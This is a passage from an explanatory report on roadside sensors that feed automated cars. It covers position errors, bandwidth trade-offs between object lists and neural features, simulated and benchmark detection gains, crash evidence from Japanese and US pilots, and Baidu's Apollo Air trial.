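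The car also has to decide how long to wait for roadside data. Its planner needs a fresh list of objects at regular intervals, so a roadside report that arrives late is left out of that update. In their road tests, Liu and colleagues found that a car that merged only reports with the same time stamp as its own measurements missed about 30 per cent of the roadside reports. They suggest that the car reuse the last report during short network interruptions, which they consider tolerable for about 0.6 seconds, and use a forecast during longer ones. The roadside computer predicts each object's path for the next five seconds, while the car's lighter software predicts only half a second ahead, so a roadside forecast sent before the interruption remains usable for longer. But that forecast draws only on what the roadside computer has tracked. If the car recorded the first part of a cyclist's path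 and the roadside sensors recorded the rest, a prediction based on both parts would be better than one based on either alone.

Once the cyclist is on the car's list, prediction and planning handle her like any other road user, and a careful planner leaves her more room because her position is less certain.

### How far off the position can be

That uncertainty comes mainly from delay and misalignment. The table shows calculations for a few typical cases, using the highest speeds and longest distances likely at a city junction.

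| Source of error | Assumption | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of 100 ms, no correction | Road user moving at 50 km/h | 1.4 m |
| Delay of 300 ms, no correction | Road user moving at 50 km/h | 4.2 m |
| Delay of 300 ms, corrected for speed | Road user braking at 4 m/s² | 0.18 m |
| Clocks 50 ms apart | Road user moving at 50 km/h | 0.7 m |
| Roadside lidar 0.5° out of line | Road user 80 m from the lidar | 0.7 m |

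The third row shows the effect of a simple correction, in which the software assumes that a road user keeps a constant speed and direction. The remaining error is about ½aτ², where a is the road user's acceleration and τ is the delay. For 4 m/s² and 0.3 seconds, that is ½ × 4 × 0.09 = 0.18 metres. The error grows with the square of the delay, so at 0.9 seconds it would be 1.6 metres. The formula also assumes that the tracked speed is correct. An error of 1 metre per second in that speed adds another 0.3 metres over 0.3 seconds.

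Such corrections don't help with misalignment, because a lidar that points half a degree off produces a smooth, plausible track in the wrong place. Errors in the car's estimate of its own position and heading displace the track in the same way. Satellite positioning with correction signals is accurate to centimetres in the open, but tunnels and tall buildings block or reflect the signals (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks*). Satellite positioning is therefore least dependable in built-up streets, where occlusion is common.

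Real recordings support the view that misalignment is a larger problem than delay. In *CoMET*, Sun, Huang and Cao (2026) merged roadside and onboard object lists from V2X-Seq, a public set of paired recordings. They scored the result by average precision (AP), a 0-to-100 measure of how completely and correctly a detector finds labelled objects. Adding the roadside lists raised AP over the car's own detector by 1.0 point with only the positions available live, and by 7.4 points with corrections that the dataset's makers had worked out afterwards. A delay of 400 ms lowered AP by only about 2 points.

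The score exaggerates the practical difference somewhat. Sun and colleagues counted a detection only if its box overlapped the true one by at least 70 per cent, so the detection of a car 1.8 metres wide fails if its box is about 0.3 metres to one side. A planner could allow for an error that small. But in about a fifth of the frames where at least three objects appeared in both views, the two sets of labels disagreed by more than 1.5 metres, enough to put the cyclist in the wrong lane. The 7.4 points are also approximate, because the makers' correction was a placeholder of zero in 28 per cent of the test messages.

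The car can correct this error because it shifts every object in a message by nearly the same amount. If the car and the pole both detect a parked van, and the pole reports the van 80 cm too far north, its reported position for the hidden cyclist is probably about 80 cm too far north as well. *VIPS*, a 2022 system on campus lampposts, lined up the two views by matching the pattern of objects in them. It did so in 58 ms on average, extended the car's perception range by 140 per cent and sent 47 times less data than earlier methods.

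Matching each message separately fails when the two views have nothing in common, as happened with 38 per cent of the messages Sun and colleagues tested. The shift between the views changes slowly, so their software tracks it over time and uses the last estimate when a message can't be matched. This recovered just over half of the accuracy lost to misalignment. The tracked shift was still wrong by about 0.4 metres on average, so a planner should leave at least that much extra room.

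### Raw points, neural features or object lists

So far we have assumed that the pole sends a finished object list. It could instead send raw or partly processed measurements and leave more of the processing to the car's software.

Merging raw measurements preserves the most information. Several lidars may each record too few points on the cyclist to detect her, but their combined points may be enough. In Waterloo, merging the nodes raised the average number of points on a bicycle from 23 to 60. In principle, any maker's software can read a list of points, provided it has the lidar's exact position at the time. The obstacle is bandwidth. A lidar with 128 beams that takes 1,024 readings per beam ten times a second produces 1.3 million points a second. At 16 bytes a point, that is about 168 Mbit/s, more than 800 times the rate for the 50-object list.

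The middle option is to send neural features, the grid of numbers that a neural network computes from the raw data before it picks out objects. Most recent research has focused on features, which take less space than raw points and keep some evidence of objects that the sender was not sure enough to list. But only a network trained to read these features can use them, so two carmakers and a roadside supplier would have to share a network, or train theirs together, and keep them matched through every software update. Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026) add in *CooperScene* that most methods also assume that all participants have similar sensors.

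Features are too large for today's direct radio as well. Wu and colleagues put C-V2X radios on three cars and a traffic-light pole in California and measured how long the features from six published methods would take to arrive. The table compares their results for one sender with the 5G measurements from Waterloo.

| Payload | Size per update | Average delay | Link | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
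| Object list | 1–2 KB | 24 ms | 5G, pole to server | Ning and colleagues |
| Lidar points without the ground | 30–40 KB | 44 ms | 5G, pole to server | Ning and colleagues |
| Features, most compact method | 59.5 KB | 298 ms | C-V2X direct | Wu and colleagues |
| Two compressed photographs | 500–600 KB | 2.2 s, with 64% lost | 5G, pole to server | Ning and colleagues |
| Features, largest method | 10 MB | 64 s | C-V2X direct | Wu and colleagues |

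No method delivered its features within 100 ms. The most compact one moved data at about 1.6 Mbit/s. At that rate, the 50-object list would take 12.5 ms to send, and a single sweep of the 128-beam lidar would take more than ten seconds. The 5G link carried trimmed lidar points much faster, so a city may have to use the mobile network to share more than object lists.

Features that arrive late can be worse than none. Wu and colleagues tested the largest method with two other cars and the pole all sending. It scored 75 on a looser accuracy measure when they assumed an unlimited network, but 23 with the real radio's delays. The score with the real radio fell as more senders joined because they competed for the same channel. Many studies that report gains from sharing features assume an ideal channel, a flaw *CoDS* (2025) also identifies, so their results are poor evidence of what a city would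 get.

Finished object lists take the least data to send, and they are the only one of the three options with an established message format that different makers can use. They omit any cyclist whom neither the car nor the roadside sensors detected with enough confidence to list. Even so, they can compete on accuracy once the software corrects the alignment. In tests by Sun and colleagues, corrected lists scored 3.7 points higher than the best feature-sharing method at the strict threshold, but feature-sharing did best at a looser threshold once it had the same correction. Ning and colleagues' deployed system sends lists, and they suggest reserving trimmed lidar points for places such as pedestrian crossings, where the extra detail helps most.

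### Sending a car only what it lacks

A sender can also save bandwidth by leaving out what the car already knows. Earlier methods mostly selected the parts of the scene where the sender's detector was most confident it had found something. In *Fresh, Not Full*, Yang, Xu and Yang (2026) tested that rule on the California recordings, replayed with a delay of 893 ms, the time Wu and colleagues had measured for compact features from three senders. The delay cut AP from 23.8 to 17.0. Yang, Xu and Yang then added a small stream of fresh features and compared ways of choosing which parts of the scene to cover.

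Choosing what to send by detection confidence recovered less than 5 per cent of the lost accuracy, no better than choosing at random. Choosing the parts that had changed most since the receiver's last copy recovered about 80 per cent, with 6 per cent of the bytes. Choosing by confidence worked poorly because objects the detector scores highly are often stopped cars, which the receiver's old copy already shows in the right place. Sending more data could also reduce accuracy. In a smaller test, a stream nearly twice as large arrived one frame later and scored 5.4 points lower.

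To track what has changed, the sender keeps an exact copy of the receiver's current picture of the scene. For each part of the scene, it instructs the receiver to keep the old features, clear them, replace them with a prediction that both computers can make, or accept new ones. The sender allows a prediction only after checking it against the current measurement. In one example, a vehicle had moved 5.6 metres in 0.8 seconds. With full messages that arrived late, the detector missed the vehicle and reported a false detection at its old position. The selective method found the vehicle and removed the false detection. Across the test, it cut false detections of this kind by 89 per cent.

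Delay looks much more harmful in Yang and colleagues' experiment than in Sun and colleagues'. Sun and colleagues measured a loss of about 2 points at 400 ms, while Yang and colleagues measured a loss of 3.8 points from the first 100 ms alone in one set of scenes. The two experiments isolate different errors. Yang and colleagues assumed that sender and receiver always know their exact relative position, which ruled out misalignment. Their receivers also merged features from up to three senders instead of object lists from one. Neither result invalidates the other, and a real junction would have both delay and misalignment.

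The assumption of a perfect copy is also hard to meet on the street. The sender needs a separate copy for every car and has to know which messages each one received, but a roadside unit normally broadcasts and gets no acknowledgement. For broadcasts, an early 2026 draft from the European standards body ETSI describes a simpler approach, in which the sender ranks objects by how valuable the information is likely to be and includes as many as the channel has room for. A pedestrian stepping into the road would rank well above a parked car. Todisco and colleagues caution that nobody has settled how to calculate that value, which depends on the situation.

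*ITS Fairy* (Wang, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026) tailors ordinary object data more closely to each car. A server collects the object lists that cars already broadcast and records which objects each car has reported. If the server has data on the cyclist, the approaching car has not reported her, and the two are on course to pass within 5 metres of each other in the next ten seconds, the server sends the car her position and speed, but no command.

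In simulations of a lane merge and a crossroads where buildings blocked the sensors, cars using this approach recognised conflicts seconds earlier. At the merge, most of the benefit remained when 80 per cent of the server's messages were lost, provided the server rechecked the traffic at least five times a second. When it rechecked only once a second, the same loss removed most of the benefit at 100 to 120 km/h. The simulation did not model a radio channel or measure how much bandwidth the selection saved. The server also treats anything a car has reported as already known to that car. If the car mistook another rider for the hidden cyclist and reported the cyclist as seen, the server would not send the correction.

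## How much does roadside sensing improve detection and prevent crashes?

A roadside report can prevent a crash only if it gives the car time to stop when the car's own sensors would not. *CarlaNCAP* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025), a simulation study of pedestrians and cyclists at a junction, provides assumptions for a rough calculation of how much time the car needs. It assumes that the car brakes at 7.72 m/s², that communication and processing take 25 ms, and that the car reacts only after three detections in a row, at ten a second. The first detection can come up to 0.1 seconds after someone comes into view, and the third comes 0.2 seconds after the first. With the 25 ms for communication and processing, the car may start braking as late as 0.325 seconds after the person comes into view.

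Suppose a pedestrian walks out from behind a parked van at 5 km/h and comes into the car's view when she is 1.5 metres from its path. She will reach the path in 1.08 seconds. If the two are on course to meet, the car stops in time when

vt + v²/2a ≤ vT

where v is the car's speed, t is the 0.325 seconds before braking, a is the braking rate and T is the 1.08 seconds. The left side is the distance the car needs to stop, and the right side is the distance it has.

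| Speed | Distance needed | Distance available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 7.2 m | 9.0 m | Stops with 1.8 m to spare |
| 40 km/h | 11.6 m | 12.0 m | Stops with 0.4 m to spare |
| 50 km/h | 17.0 m | 15.0 m | Hits her at about 20 km/h |
| 60 km/h | 23.4 m | 18.0 m | Hits her at about 33 km/h |

Dividing both sides by v gives the highest speed from which the car can stop, v = 2a(T − t), which here is 42 km/h. Each tenth of a second of earlier warning raises that speed by 5.6 km/h. A car at 50 km/h therefore needs the warning only 0.15 seconds sooner, and if a roadside camera detects the pedestrian one second sooner, the car stops with 12 metres to spare. The car could also avoid hitting her by passing the van at 40 km/h. Driving the 50 metres before the van at that speed takes about a second longer.

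Slowing down is much less effective at preventing collisions with cyclists. A cyclist riding at 15 km/h who comes into view 1.5 metres from the car's path reaches it in 0.36 seconds, and the car could stop in time only if it were travelling at about 2 km/h or less. With one more second of warning, it could stop from 57 km/h. A view around the obstruction helps a car more when the hidden road user is moving faster.

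These figures assume a dry road and software that reacts quickly. If the car instead takes half a second to react and brakes more gently, as in the earlier parked-van example, the highest safe speed past the pedestrian falls from 42 to 25 km/h. A cautious car would then have to slow down more, which makes an early warning more valuable.

### Simulated collisions at one junction

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, tests emergency braking by driving cars towards dummies. Gamerdinger and colleagues rebuilt several of these tests in CARLA, a driving simulator. The simulated junction had 12 roadside units mounted about 7 metres up on lamp posts and traffic lights. In the scenes with a hidden pedestrian or cyclist, the car approached at 20 to 60 km/h. The researchers counted a collision as avoided if a sensor confirmed the person early enough for emergency braking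 to stop the car. The last five rows of the table come from scenes they added to the original three.

| Scene | Avoided by the car alone | Avoided with the best single roadside unit |
|---|---|---|
| Adult steps out from behind parked cars | 66% | 100% |
| Cyclist crosses from behind a wall | 33% | 100% |
| Cyclist rides ahead in plain view | 100% | 100% |
| Child steps out from behind parked cars | about 60% | up to 75% |
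| Cyclist crosses, harder version | up to 31% | up to 31% |
| Car turns across a pedestrian's path | about 25% | up to 75% |
| Car turns across a cyclist's path | 33% | up to 25% |
| Pedestrian walks ahead in plain view | 100% | up to 60% |

In the original scenes, roadside units made a large difference when something hid the pedestrian or cyclist, but no difference when the view was clear. They did less well in the five added scenes, where no single unit prevented every collision and, in two scenes, the car alone did better than the best unit. Pooling all 12 units raised the share of collisions prevented to about 95 per cent in the harder cyclist scene and 100 per cent in the scene with a turning car and a pedestrian. When the car turned across a cyclist's path, all 12 units together did no better than the car alone, because the cameras pointed at the junction and its approaches and the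 car came from outside their main field of view.

A unit's position therefore matters a great deal. In the hidden-pedestrian scene, four of the 12 units never detected the pedestrian three times in a row because they faced the incoming roads. Two others prevented every collision. Gamerdinger and colleagues conclude that two or three cameras could be enough, but they identified the best cameras after running the scenes. A city has to choose which poles to use before it knows where pedestrians will cross.

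The score for the car alone also depends on the speeds in the test. In the calculation above, the car stops in time at the five test speeds from 20 to 40 km/h and fails at the four higher ones, which would give it 56 per cent, not far from the 66 per cent in the simulation. A car that never passed parked vehicles at more than 40 km/h would score 100 per cent in the same calculation. Driverless cars can be programmed to slow down when their view is blocked, but the simulation did not include such a car, so it overstates what one would gain from the roadside units.

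The cyclist result raises a different doubt. According to the scene description, the wall hides the cyclist until 17 metres before the crossing point. The cyclist takes four seconds to cover that distance at 15 km/h, which is more than enough time for a car to stop from 60 km/h. But in the 60 km/h run, the car detected the cyclist about 1.5 seconds too late to brake. Either the wall blocked the car's view for longer than the description suggests, or the detector was slow to recognise the cyclist. The detector used only camera images, although the simulated car also had lidar, so a car with better perception might have avoided more of these collisions without roadside help.

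The study's other simplifications probably matter less. It assumed no lost messages and a delay of 25 ms, whereas reports in the Waterloo trial took 95 ms just to leave the server. An extra tenth of a second or a few lost messages would seldom have changed the result, because the best-placed units detected the pedestrian in nearly every frame, long before the car had to brake. Darkness changed detection by less than 3 percentage points in most scenes, partly because the simulated street had lamps and the car had its headlights on. The study did not report how often units detected people who were not there. In a real city, that rate would decide whether carmakers trusted the warnings.

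### Detection scores on recorded data

Simulated cameras and streets are cleaner than real ones, so recordings from real junctions are a better guide to how much more a car can detect with roadside help. Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, which are public sets of recordings with the objects labelled. Zhao, Tang and Zhang (2026) audited three of these benchmarks in *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception*. The table gives average precision (AP) or, for V2X-Real, its mean over vehicles, pedestrians and trucks (mAP).

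| Benchmark | Who shares data | Car alone | With shared data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIR-V2X (real) | One car, one roadside unit | 68.5 | 75.6 | 7.1 |
| V2X-Real (real) | Several cars and roadside units | 21.2 | 35.8 | 14.6 |
| V2X-Sim (simulated) | Several cars, one roadside unit | 88.4 | 94.8 | 6.4 |

Only the DAIR-V2X result measures the effect of a roadside unit alone on real roads, and it covers only the detection of cars. The V2X-Real gain, reported by the benchmark's makers, is twice as large, but some of it came from other connected cars. When Zhao and colleagues retrained the same type of detector for longer, on data from a sharper lidar, it reached 40.3 with shared data, and a second training run reached 39.0. Differences of about a point between methods can therefore be due to chance.

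Even the 7.1-point gain may be smaller in live use, because most of the gain that Sun and colleagues measured on an extension of the DAIR-V2X recordings depended on alignment corrections calculated after the data was recorded.

In V2X-Sim, removing the roadside unit lowered the detection score by only 0.1 points. The simulated streets contain many connected cars, so another car had usually detected whatever the unit detected. About a quarter of the monitored area was covered only by the unit, but that part contained just 5.8 per cent of the area occupied by objects. Beyond 30 metres from the car, the unit added 1.2 points. A car approaching a junction at speed needs information at that range, so an average over all distances understates the benefit.

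Zhao and colleagues also used the simulator to test what happens when one participant sends bad data. To the neural features that one participant shared, they added random noise three times as large as the features' normal variation. AP fell by only 0.7 points, because other participants had views of the same objects. Removing the corrupted participant lowered AP by 0.9 points, so a defence that perfectly identified and excluded it would not have helped. They also tried two filters that gave less weight to participants whose data appeared unreliable. These lowered AP by 13.3 and 21.1 points, mostly because they suppressed uncorrupted data.

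The filter that checked partners against the roadside unit did better than the one that checked them against the car. But the test overstates how well the system works, because it used random noise instead of a deliberate attack, and the simulator supplied several good views and a roadside unit whose exact position was known. If the only partner is a single roadside unit, no other partner's data can override bad data from it.

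#### How the choice of test changes the answer

Another test on the same recordings showed a much smaller benefit from cooperation. Zhao and colleagues first tested V2X-Real by their own rules, merging vehicles, pedestrians and trucks into one class and ignoring objects more than about 77 metres away. Sharing data then raised AP from 19.4 to 21.0, a gain of 1.6 points instead of 14.6. They caution that the two results also came from differently trained models, so the rules explain only part of the gap. The rules still plausibly hid much of the benefit, because vehicles dominated the merged class, while a second viewpoint helps most with pedestrians and trucks, and because the shorter range excluded distant objects that only partners could see.

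Even with shared data and the official rules, the detector scored 23.4 for pedestrians, compared with 64.8 for vehicles. A city that wants to protect pedestrians can learn more from the pedestrian score than from the average.

A second example concerns where roadside units help most. A unit should help more when no other connected car is nearby, which is the usual situation while few cars have the equipment. On the smaller of two sets of test recordings, the unit added 3.4 points in frames with no other connected car and 0.2 points in frames with at least one. However, this gap may partly reflect other differences, because the frames without connected cars came from entirely different scenes and showed objects farther away, at an average of 42 metres compared with 30.

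On a broader set of recordings, the ratio fell to 3.3. It fell to 1.7 when Zhao and colleagues compared frames within the one scene that contained both conditions. The effect stayed in the same direction, but its size depended on the scenes and on whether they measured the gain in points or as a percentage of the starting score. They write that the ratio never exceeds four on the broader set, however it is read, but their table lists 7.6 for the fully trained model. That model's ratio is below four, at 3.9, only when the gains are measured as percentages. The 7.6 comes from dividing a gain of 3.8 points by a gain of 0.5, so a small change in the smaller gain would change it substantially.

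The recordings also differ in how often a car has a partner nearby. In the smaller set, 27 per cent of frames had no partner within 70 metres, and only 43 per cent had a roadside unit in range. Of 1,253 frames counted from the broader set, only 7 had no partner. A city that based its estimate on the broader set would expect cars to have help almost everywhere, which a few equipped junctions could not provide.

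#### Where a roadside view helps

The benefit of a roadside unit depends at least as much on the type of road as on the detector. Bae, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Infrastructure in Collaborative Perception*, replaced one cooperating car with a roadside unit in simulated scenes and left the rest unchanged. With perfect data, the swap raised average precision (AP) by 4.9 to 7.6 points, depending on the detector. At a motorway merge, where traffic hid the main road from the cooperating car, the gain was 17 to 21 points. In a scene that spanned two junctions, the swap lowered AP by 3.5 to 11 points. The unit could see only one of the junctions, and the car it replaced had provided more useful views.

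Adding noise to the shared data reduced the average gain from the swap to between 0.8 and 1.6 points. Imperfect alignment takes away some of the advantage of a roadside unit's long view, because the same angle error causes a larger position error at greater distances.

A better roadside lidar also helps, but with diminishing returns. In *RESOLVE*, Ding, Song and colleagues (2026) mounted lidars with 16, 64 and 128 beams side by side at a city junction. CenterPoint, a widely used detector, scored 79.9 mAP with 16 beams, 86.4 with 64 and 87.4 with 128. These scores are much higher than those on V2X-Real, which does not show that roadside sensors detect better than those on cars, because the scoring rules differ and the *RESOLVE* sensors watched a single junction.

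### Why a better score may not mean fewer crashes

Average precision counts every labelled object equally. Suppose a recording contains 1,000 objects, of which 999 are in plain view of the car and one is a child behind a van. A roadside camera that finds the child raises the share of objects found by only 0.1 percentage points, but it may prevent the only crash in the recording. Another camera might add several points by finding distant cars that will never come near. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether the 0.1-point drop in V2X-Sim without the roadside unit is trivial or important.

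Avoiding a collision also depends on when the car detects the hazard. A few detections are enough if they come before the last moment to brake, but later ones don't help. In CarlaNCAP, the car on its own detected the hidden pedestrian in 14 per cent of frames but avoided 66 per cent of the collisions. For the hidden cyclist, the figures were 5 and 33 per cent.

If a roadside unit reports a pedestrian who is not there, the car may stop sharply and be hit from behind. A system that prevented some pedestrian crashes could therefore add front-to-rear crashes, which are already the largest group of injury crashes in Waymo's record. To estimate a crash rate from a detection score, researchers would need to know how often people emerge from behind obstructions, how fast the car is going when they do, and how the car responds to true and false reports.

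Near misses are more common than crashes, so researchers often count them instead. One standard measure is time to collision, the time left before two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Another is post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. Salah, Li and Wang (2026) reviewed 56 sources on such measures in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* and noted that post-encroachment time is available only after the event. It can therefore help a city find dangerous junctions but cannot warn a car in advance.

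Both measures require a continuous track for each person and vehicle. Salah and colleagues warn that a roadside system can do well on detection benchmarks and still produce tracks too unstable to identify near misses. For example, it may lose a cyclist behind a bus and then identify her as a new person, or confuse her with another rider. These errors would barely lower its average precision score, which is based on detections in individual frames.

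Shang and Li (2026), in *Roadside LiDAR for Cooperative Safety Auditing at Urban Intersections*, ran into these problems at a junction in New York City. They trained a detector on 8,000 hand-labelled frames from one roadside lidar and used its tracks to look for near misses. Their formula for time to collision was

−Δp·Δv / |Δv|²

where Δp is the position of one road user relative to the other and Δv is their relative velocity. Strictly, this is the time until the two are closest. It also falls towards zero when a lorry and a bicycle pass each other at a safe distance, so the software had to check the gap between them as well.

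In the event Shang and Li examined most closely, the time to collision between a heavy vehicle and a bicycle fell below one second. Measured only along the vehicle's direction of travel, it stayed above the level that would call for hard braking. They conclude that the danger came from sideways movement, and a warning system that looked only straight ahead could have missed it. People reviewed the candidate events and rejected false ones caused by broken tracks and wrong lane assignments. The system analysed events afterwards and sent nothing to cars, so it provides no evidence on whether roadside sensing prevents crashes.

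### Crash records from live systems

Japan has some of the longest experience with roadside sensors that warn drivers. In 1992 the Hanshin Expressway began using cameras to detect stopped vehicles on a sharp, descending bend and warn the drivers behind. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *In Japan, a real-time incident detection and warning system* (2000) reports that the system cut the time taken to warn following drivers from eight minutes to two seconds, and that secondary crashes, in which later vehicles run into an earlier crash, fell by half. *Establishment of comfortable and safe cruise environment*, a page from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), reports that the ratio of secondary crashes fell by 43 per cent, from 2.8 per cent before the system to 1.6 per cent after.

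A later Japanese trial, in 2005, sent the warning into the car. MLIT's *A field trial at Sangubashi curve on the Metropolitan Expressway* describes a roadside sensor that detected queues and slow or stopped vehicles at a blind curve in Tokyo. A beacon about 300 metres before the curve passed this information to car navigation units. Accidents at the curve fell sharply after the system was installed. A self-driving car could use a similar arrangement, with one sensor watching a blind spot and a radio link to approaching vehicles.

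However, both roads had a particular problem with crashes at bends, and the operators had good reason to equip the worst bends first. A bend with an unusually bad record tends to improve in later years even if nobody changes anything, because some of the earlier crashes were bad luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate it from the effect of the equipment.

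Some American evidence on roadside warning signs has the same weakness. These signs flash at drivers on one road when a sensor detects a vehicle on the crossing road. A simple before-and-after study in Missouri, summarised by the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), found 28 per cent fewer crashes and 72 per cent fewer severe ones at junctions with signs on the major road. A stronger design compares a junction's crashes after signs are installed with an estimate of how many it would have had without them, based on its own crash history and on similar junctions that have no signs. FHWA used this method to study the signs at rural junctions in Minnesota, Missouri and North Carolina.

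These systems make it plausible that roadside sensors can prevent crashes, at least where drivers have a poor view and no other warning. But they all warned human drivers, and a driver who isn't expecting a stopped car around a bend gains more from a warning than an automated car that has already slowed because it can't see far enough ahead to stop.

#### The American connected-vehicle pilots

The United States has also tested V2X warnings in ordinary traffic. In 2015 the federal government chose New York City, Tampa and Wyoming for pilots that received a combined $45 million. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program (2024 Update)* (2024) reports safety results for the warnings given and drivers' responses to them, but not for crashes. Red-light warnings cut red-light running by 41 per cent in New York, for example, and half of the Wyoming drivers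 warned about roadworks or winter weather slowed down.

Balke, Simek and Rafferty (2022), in *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program Independent Evaluation*, summarized the three sites' findings on crashes. The evidence from Tampa was too limited to show any change. The initial version of Tampa's lidar-based pedestrian warning was unreliable, and two of the car-to-car warnings produced many false alarms.

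In Wyoming, the crash rate on the test motorway fell by 19 per cent, from 0.86 to 0.70, but the share of crashes in work zones rose and fatal and incapacitating crashes became slightly more common. Only about 325 vehicles on 402 miles of road had the equipment, so the pilot probably contributed little to these changes.

The New York figures look stronger, but they provide little evidence about the technology. Talas, Opie and colleagues (2021), who ran the analysis, explain in *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program Phase 3* that privacy rules prevented them from finding out which crashes involved equipped vehicles, so they counted crashes among all vehicles in the city. Rear-end crashes that caused only property damage fell by 9.4 per cent, and sideswipes of the same kind fell by 15 per cent. Both changes were statistically significant, while the falls in injury crashes were smaller and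 could have been chance.

About 3,000 vehicles had the equipment, and Talas and colleagues expected its effect to be marginal beside those of the pandemic and the city's other safety work. The raw number of crashes rose, and the decreases appeared only after an adjustment for returning traffic. The warnings aimed at these crashes also came from other cars, so even a real effect would have been evidence for car-to-car radio, not for roadside sensors.

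New York did test a roadside pedestrian warning, which was in principle the most important field test for the hidden-pedestrian problem. It produced only 20 usable warnings between January and September 2021, partly because a fault in the signal controllers prevented any warnings until late April. Drivers braked hard in two of the 20 cases. The system recorded that someone was on the crossing but not where, so the researchers could not tell how close any vehicle had come to a pedestrian.

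Simulations of the same warnings gave much better results. The pedestrian warning gave simulated drivers 1.8 more seconds before a potential collision in the closest encounters (measured at the 15th percentile). For a blind-spot warning, the simulated gain was 2.4 seconds, but records from real vehicles showed a change of about −0.1 seconds, indistinguishable from zero. The field samples were too small to refute the simulations, with only 15 close blind-spot encounters.

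One warning did show a clear benefit in the field. Drivers alerted to crossing traffic at junctions had almost three seconds more in the closest encounters, although this is based on only 29 events. The alert relied on a radio in the other vehicle, so it would miss vehicles without one, which a roadside sensor might detect.

False alarms can reduce these benefits. In the New York pilot, which had 470 roadside units, about 40 per cent of the drivers surveyed named false alerts as a concern, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *NYC Connected Vehicle Pilot Found That 83 Percent of Participants Felt Safer* (2022). Slightly more complained of too many alerts, while 38 per cent said the alerts helped them drive more safely. The developer of an automated car would have to decide how much weight to give a source that is often wrong.

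#### What a trial with driverless cars would need

No published study appears to have compared crashes before and after a live roadside system began sending observed data to driverless cars, partly because the crashes such a system might prevent are now rare. Waymo's cars have an injury crash with another vehicle at an intersection, or with a pedestrian or cyclist, about once every nine million miles.

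If roadside data halved that rate, researchers would need roughly 430 million miles of driving with the data and the same distance without it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. This estimate comes from a standard sample-size calculation, with about 49 crashes expected among cars without the data and 24 or 25 among cars with it. At the four million miles a week that Waymo reported in June 2026, its whole fleet would take about four years to drive the combined distance, and half of those miles would have to be on streets with working roadside sensors.

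Counting near misses could give an answer sooner, provided that fewer near misses reliably mean fewer crashes. In Indiana, flashing warning signs at rural junctions reduced crashes, but very close crossings were not significantly rarer at junctions with the signs than at those without. Researchers could instead run a trial that records each time a roadside unit detects a hidden person before the car does, then calculate from the car's speed and position whether the car would have stopped anyway. This would measure the time gained directly, and the cars would not have to act on the roadside data before researchers knew how often it was wrong.

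## Can roadside sensors replace the car's own?

Roadside sensors have so far supplemented the car's own. A bolder proposal is to remove the car's cameras, radar and lidar and leave all the sensing to the road. One set of sensors at a junction would then serve every passing car, and a self-driving car might cost little more than an ordinary one. A Chinese project tried this at public junctions in 2021, and German companies have used it commercially in a parking garage and in factories.

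### Apollo Air

Baidu, the Chinese internet company behind the Apollo Go robotaxis, launched Apollo Air in May 2021 with Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research. Small roadside sensors detected the traffic, and 5G and V2X radio carried the results to a car that used no sensors of its own. In Huanqiu's news report on the launch, *百度与清华联手发布Apollo Air计划* (2021), Baidu's product manager Tao Ji likened this to replacing the perception part of a stable self-driving system. The rest of the driving software therefore presumably stayed in place. The partners tested the system at several junctions they had upgraded in Beijing, Guangzhou and Cangzhou.

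Baidu called the result Level 4, but Tao's more detailed claim was only that a car with limited computing power and no sensors could manage "some" high-level automated driving on an equipped stretch. Ding (2021) reported for the news outlet Caixin Global that Baidu also admitted it had not worked out how to make rides safer in bad weather and poor light. Press accounts of the launch don't include the distance driven, the number of interventions, the collision record or whether a safety driver sat in the car. The tests make it plausible that a car can cross an equipped junction on roadside data alone, but they don't show how often it would fail.

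*Baidu and Tsinghua University introduce Apollo Air to empower autonomous driving* (Butcher, 2021) reports that Baidu wanted a reliable redundant source for self-driving cars, but had little chance to examine the defects of roadside sensing while cars relied on their own perception. Selling cars without sensors may therefore never have been its main aim. Testing without onboard sensors makes sense as an experiment, because when they are on, they make up for the roadside system's mistakes, and engineers may never notice those mistakes.

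A white paper from the same partners a month later was more ambitious. It graded roads from C0 to C5 and argued that cars can be less capable on smarter roads. On a C4 road, a car with only driver assistance would be able to drive itself, according to Huanqiu's *车路协同技术创新白皮书发布* (2021). But by the second edition, in December 2022, Baidu was promoting a more modest product for cars that would keep their sensors and drivers. Apollo Air Auto sent Level 2 cars early prompts to slow down, change lanes or hand over to the driver, and showed signal countdowns on the dashboard. Baidu hoped to serve 10 million cars in 30 cities within three years, as Huanqiu's *车路协同自动驾驶白皮书* (2022) reports.

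In November 2023 Baidu moved its vehicle-road unit out of the driving group and into the cloud business, after reports of heavy layoffs. According to TMTPost (2023), difficulties in developing the technology were probably part of the reason.

Baidu's robotaxis have kept their onboard sensors. The RT6 model has 38 (8 lidars, 6 radars, 12 ultrasonic sensors and 12 cameras), according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Baidu reveals low-cost Level 4 AV for 2023 deployment on Apollo Go*. In March 2026 the lidar maker RoboSense (2026) announced that it would supply factory-fitted lidars with a 360-degree view for the next generation. In November 2026 Baidu launched a simulator that produces artificial camera and lidar data to train a fleet for worldwide use, as ChinaTechNews.com reports in *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). Such a fleet could hardly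 depend on roadside sensors, because most cities lack them.

The robotaxis may still benefit from roadside data where it exists. Baidu's chief scientist for the technology said in 2022 that problems had fallen by more than 80 per cent at upgraded junctions in Beijing, but Baidu sells the technology, and it is unclear what counted as a problem. Roadside support for cars with their own sensors also remains national policy in China. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *自动驾驶发展现状及趋势*, a Chinese review of the field, describe vehicle-road-cloud integration as one of the world's two main paths, alongside the Western approach centred on the individual car.

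### The forecast of a half-price car

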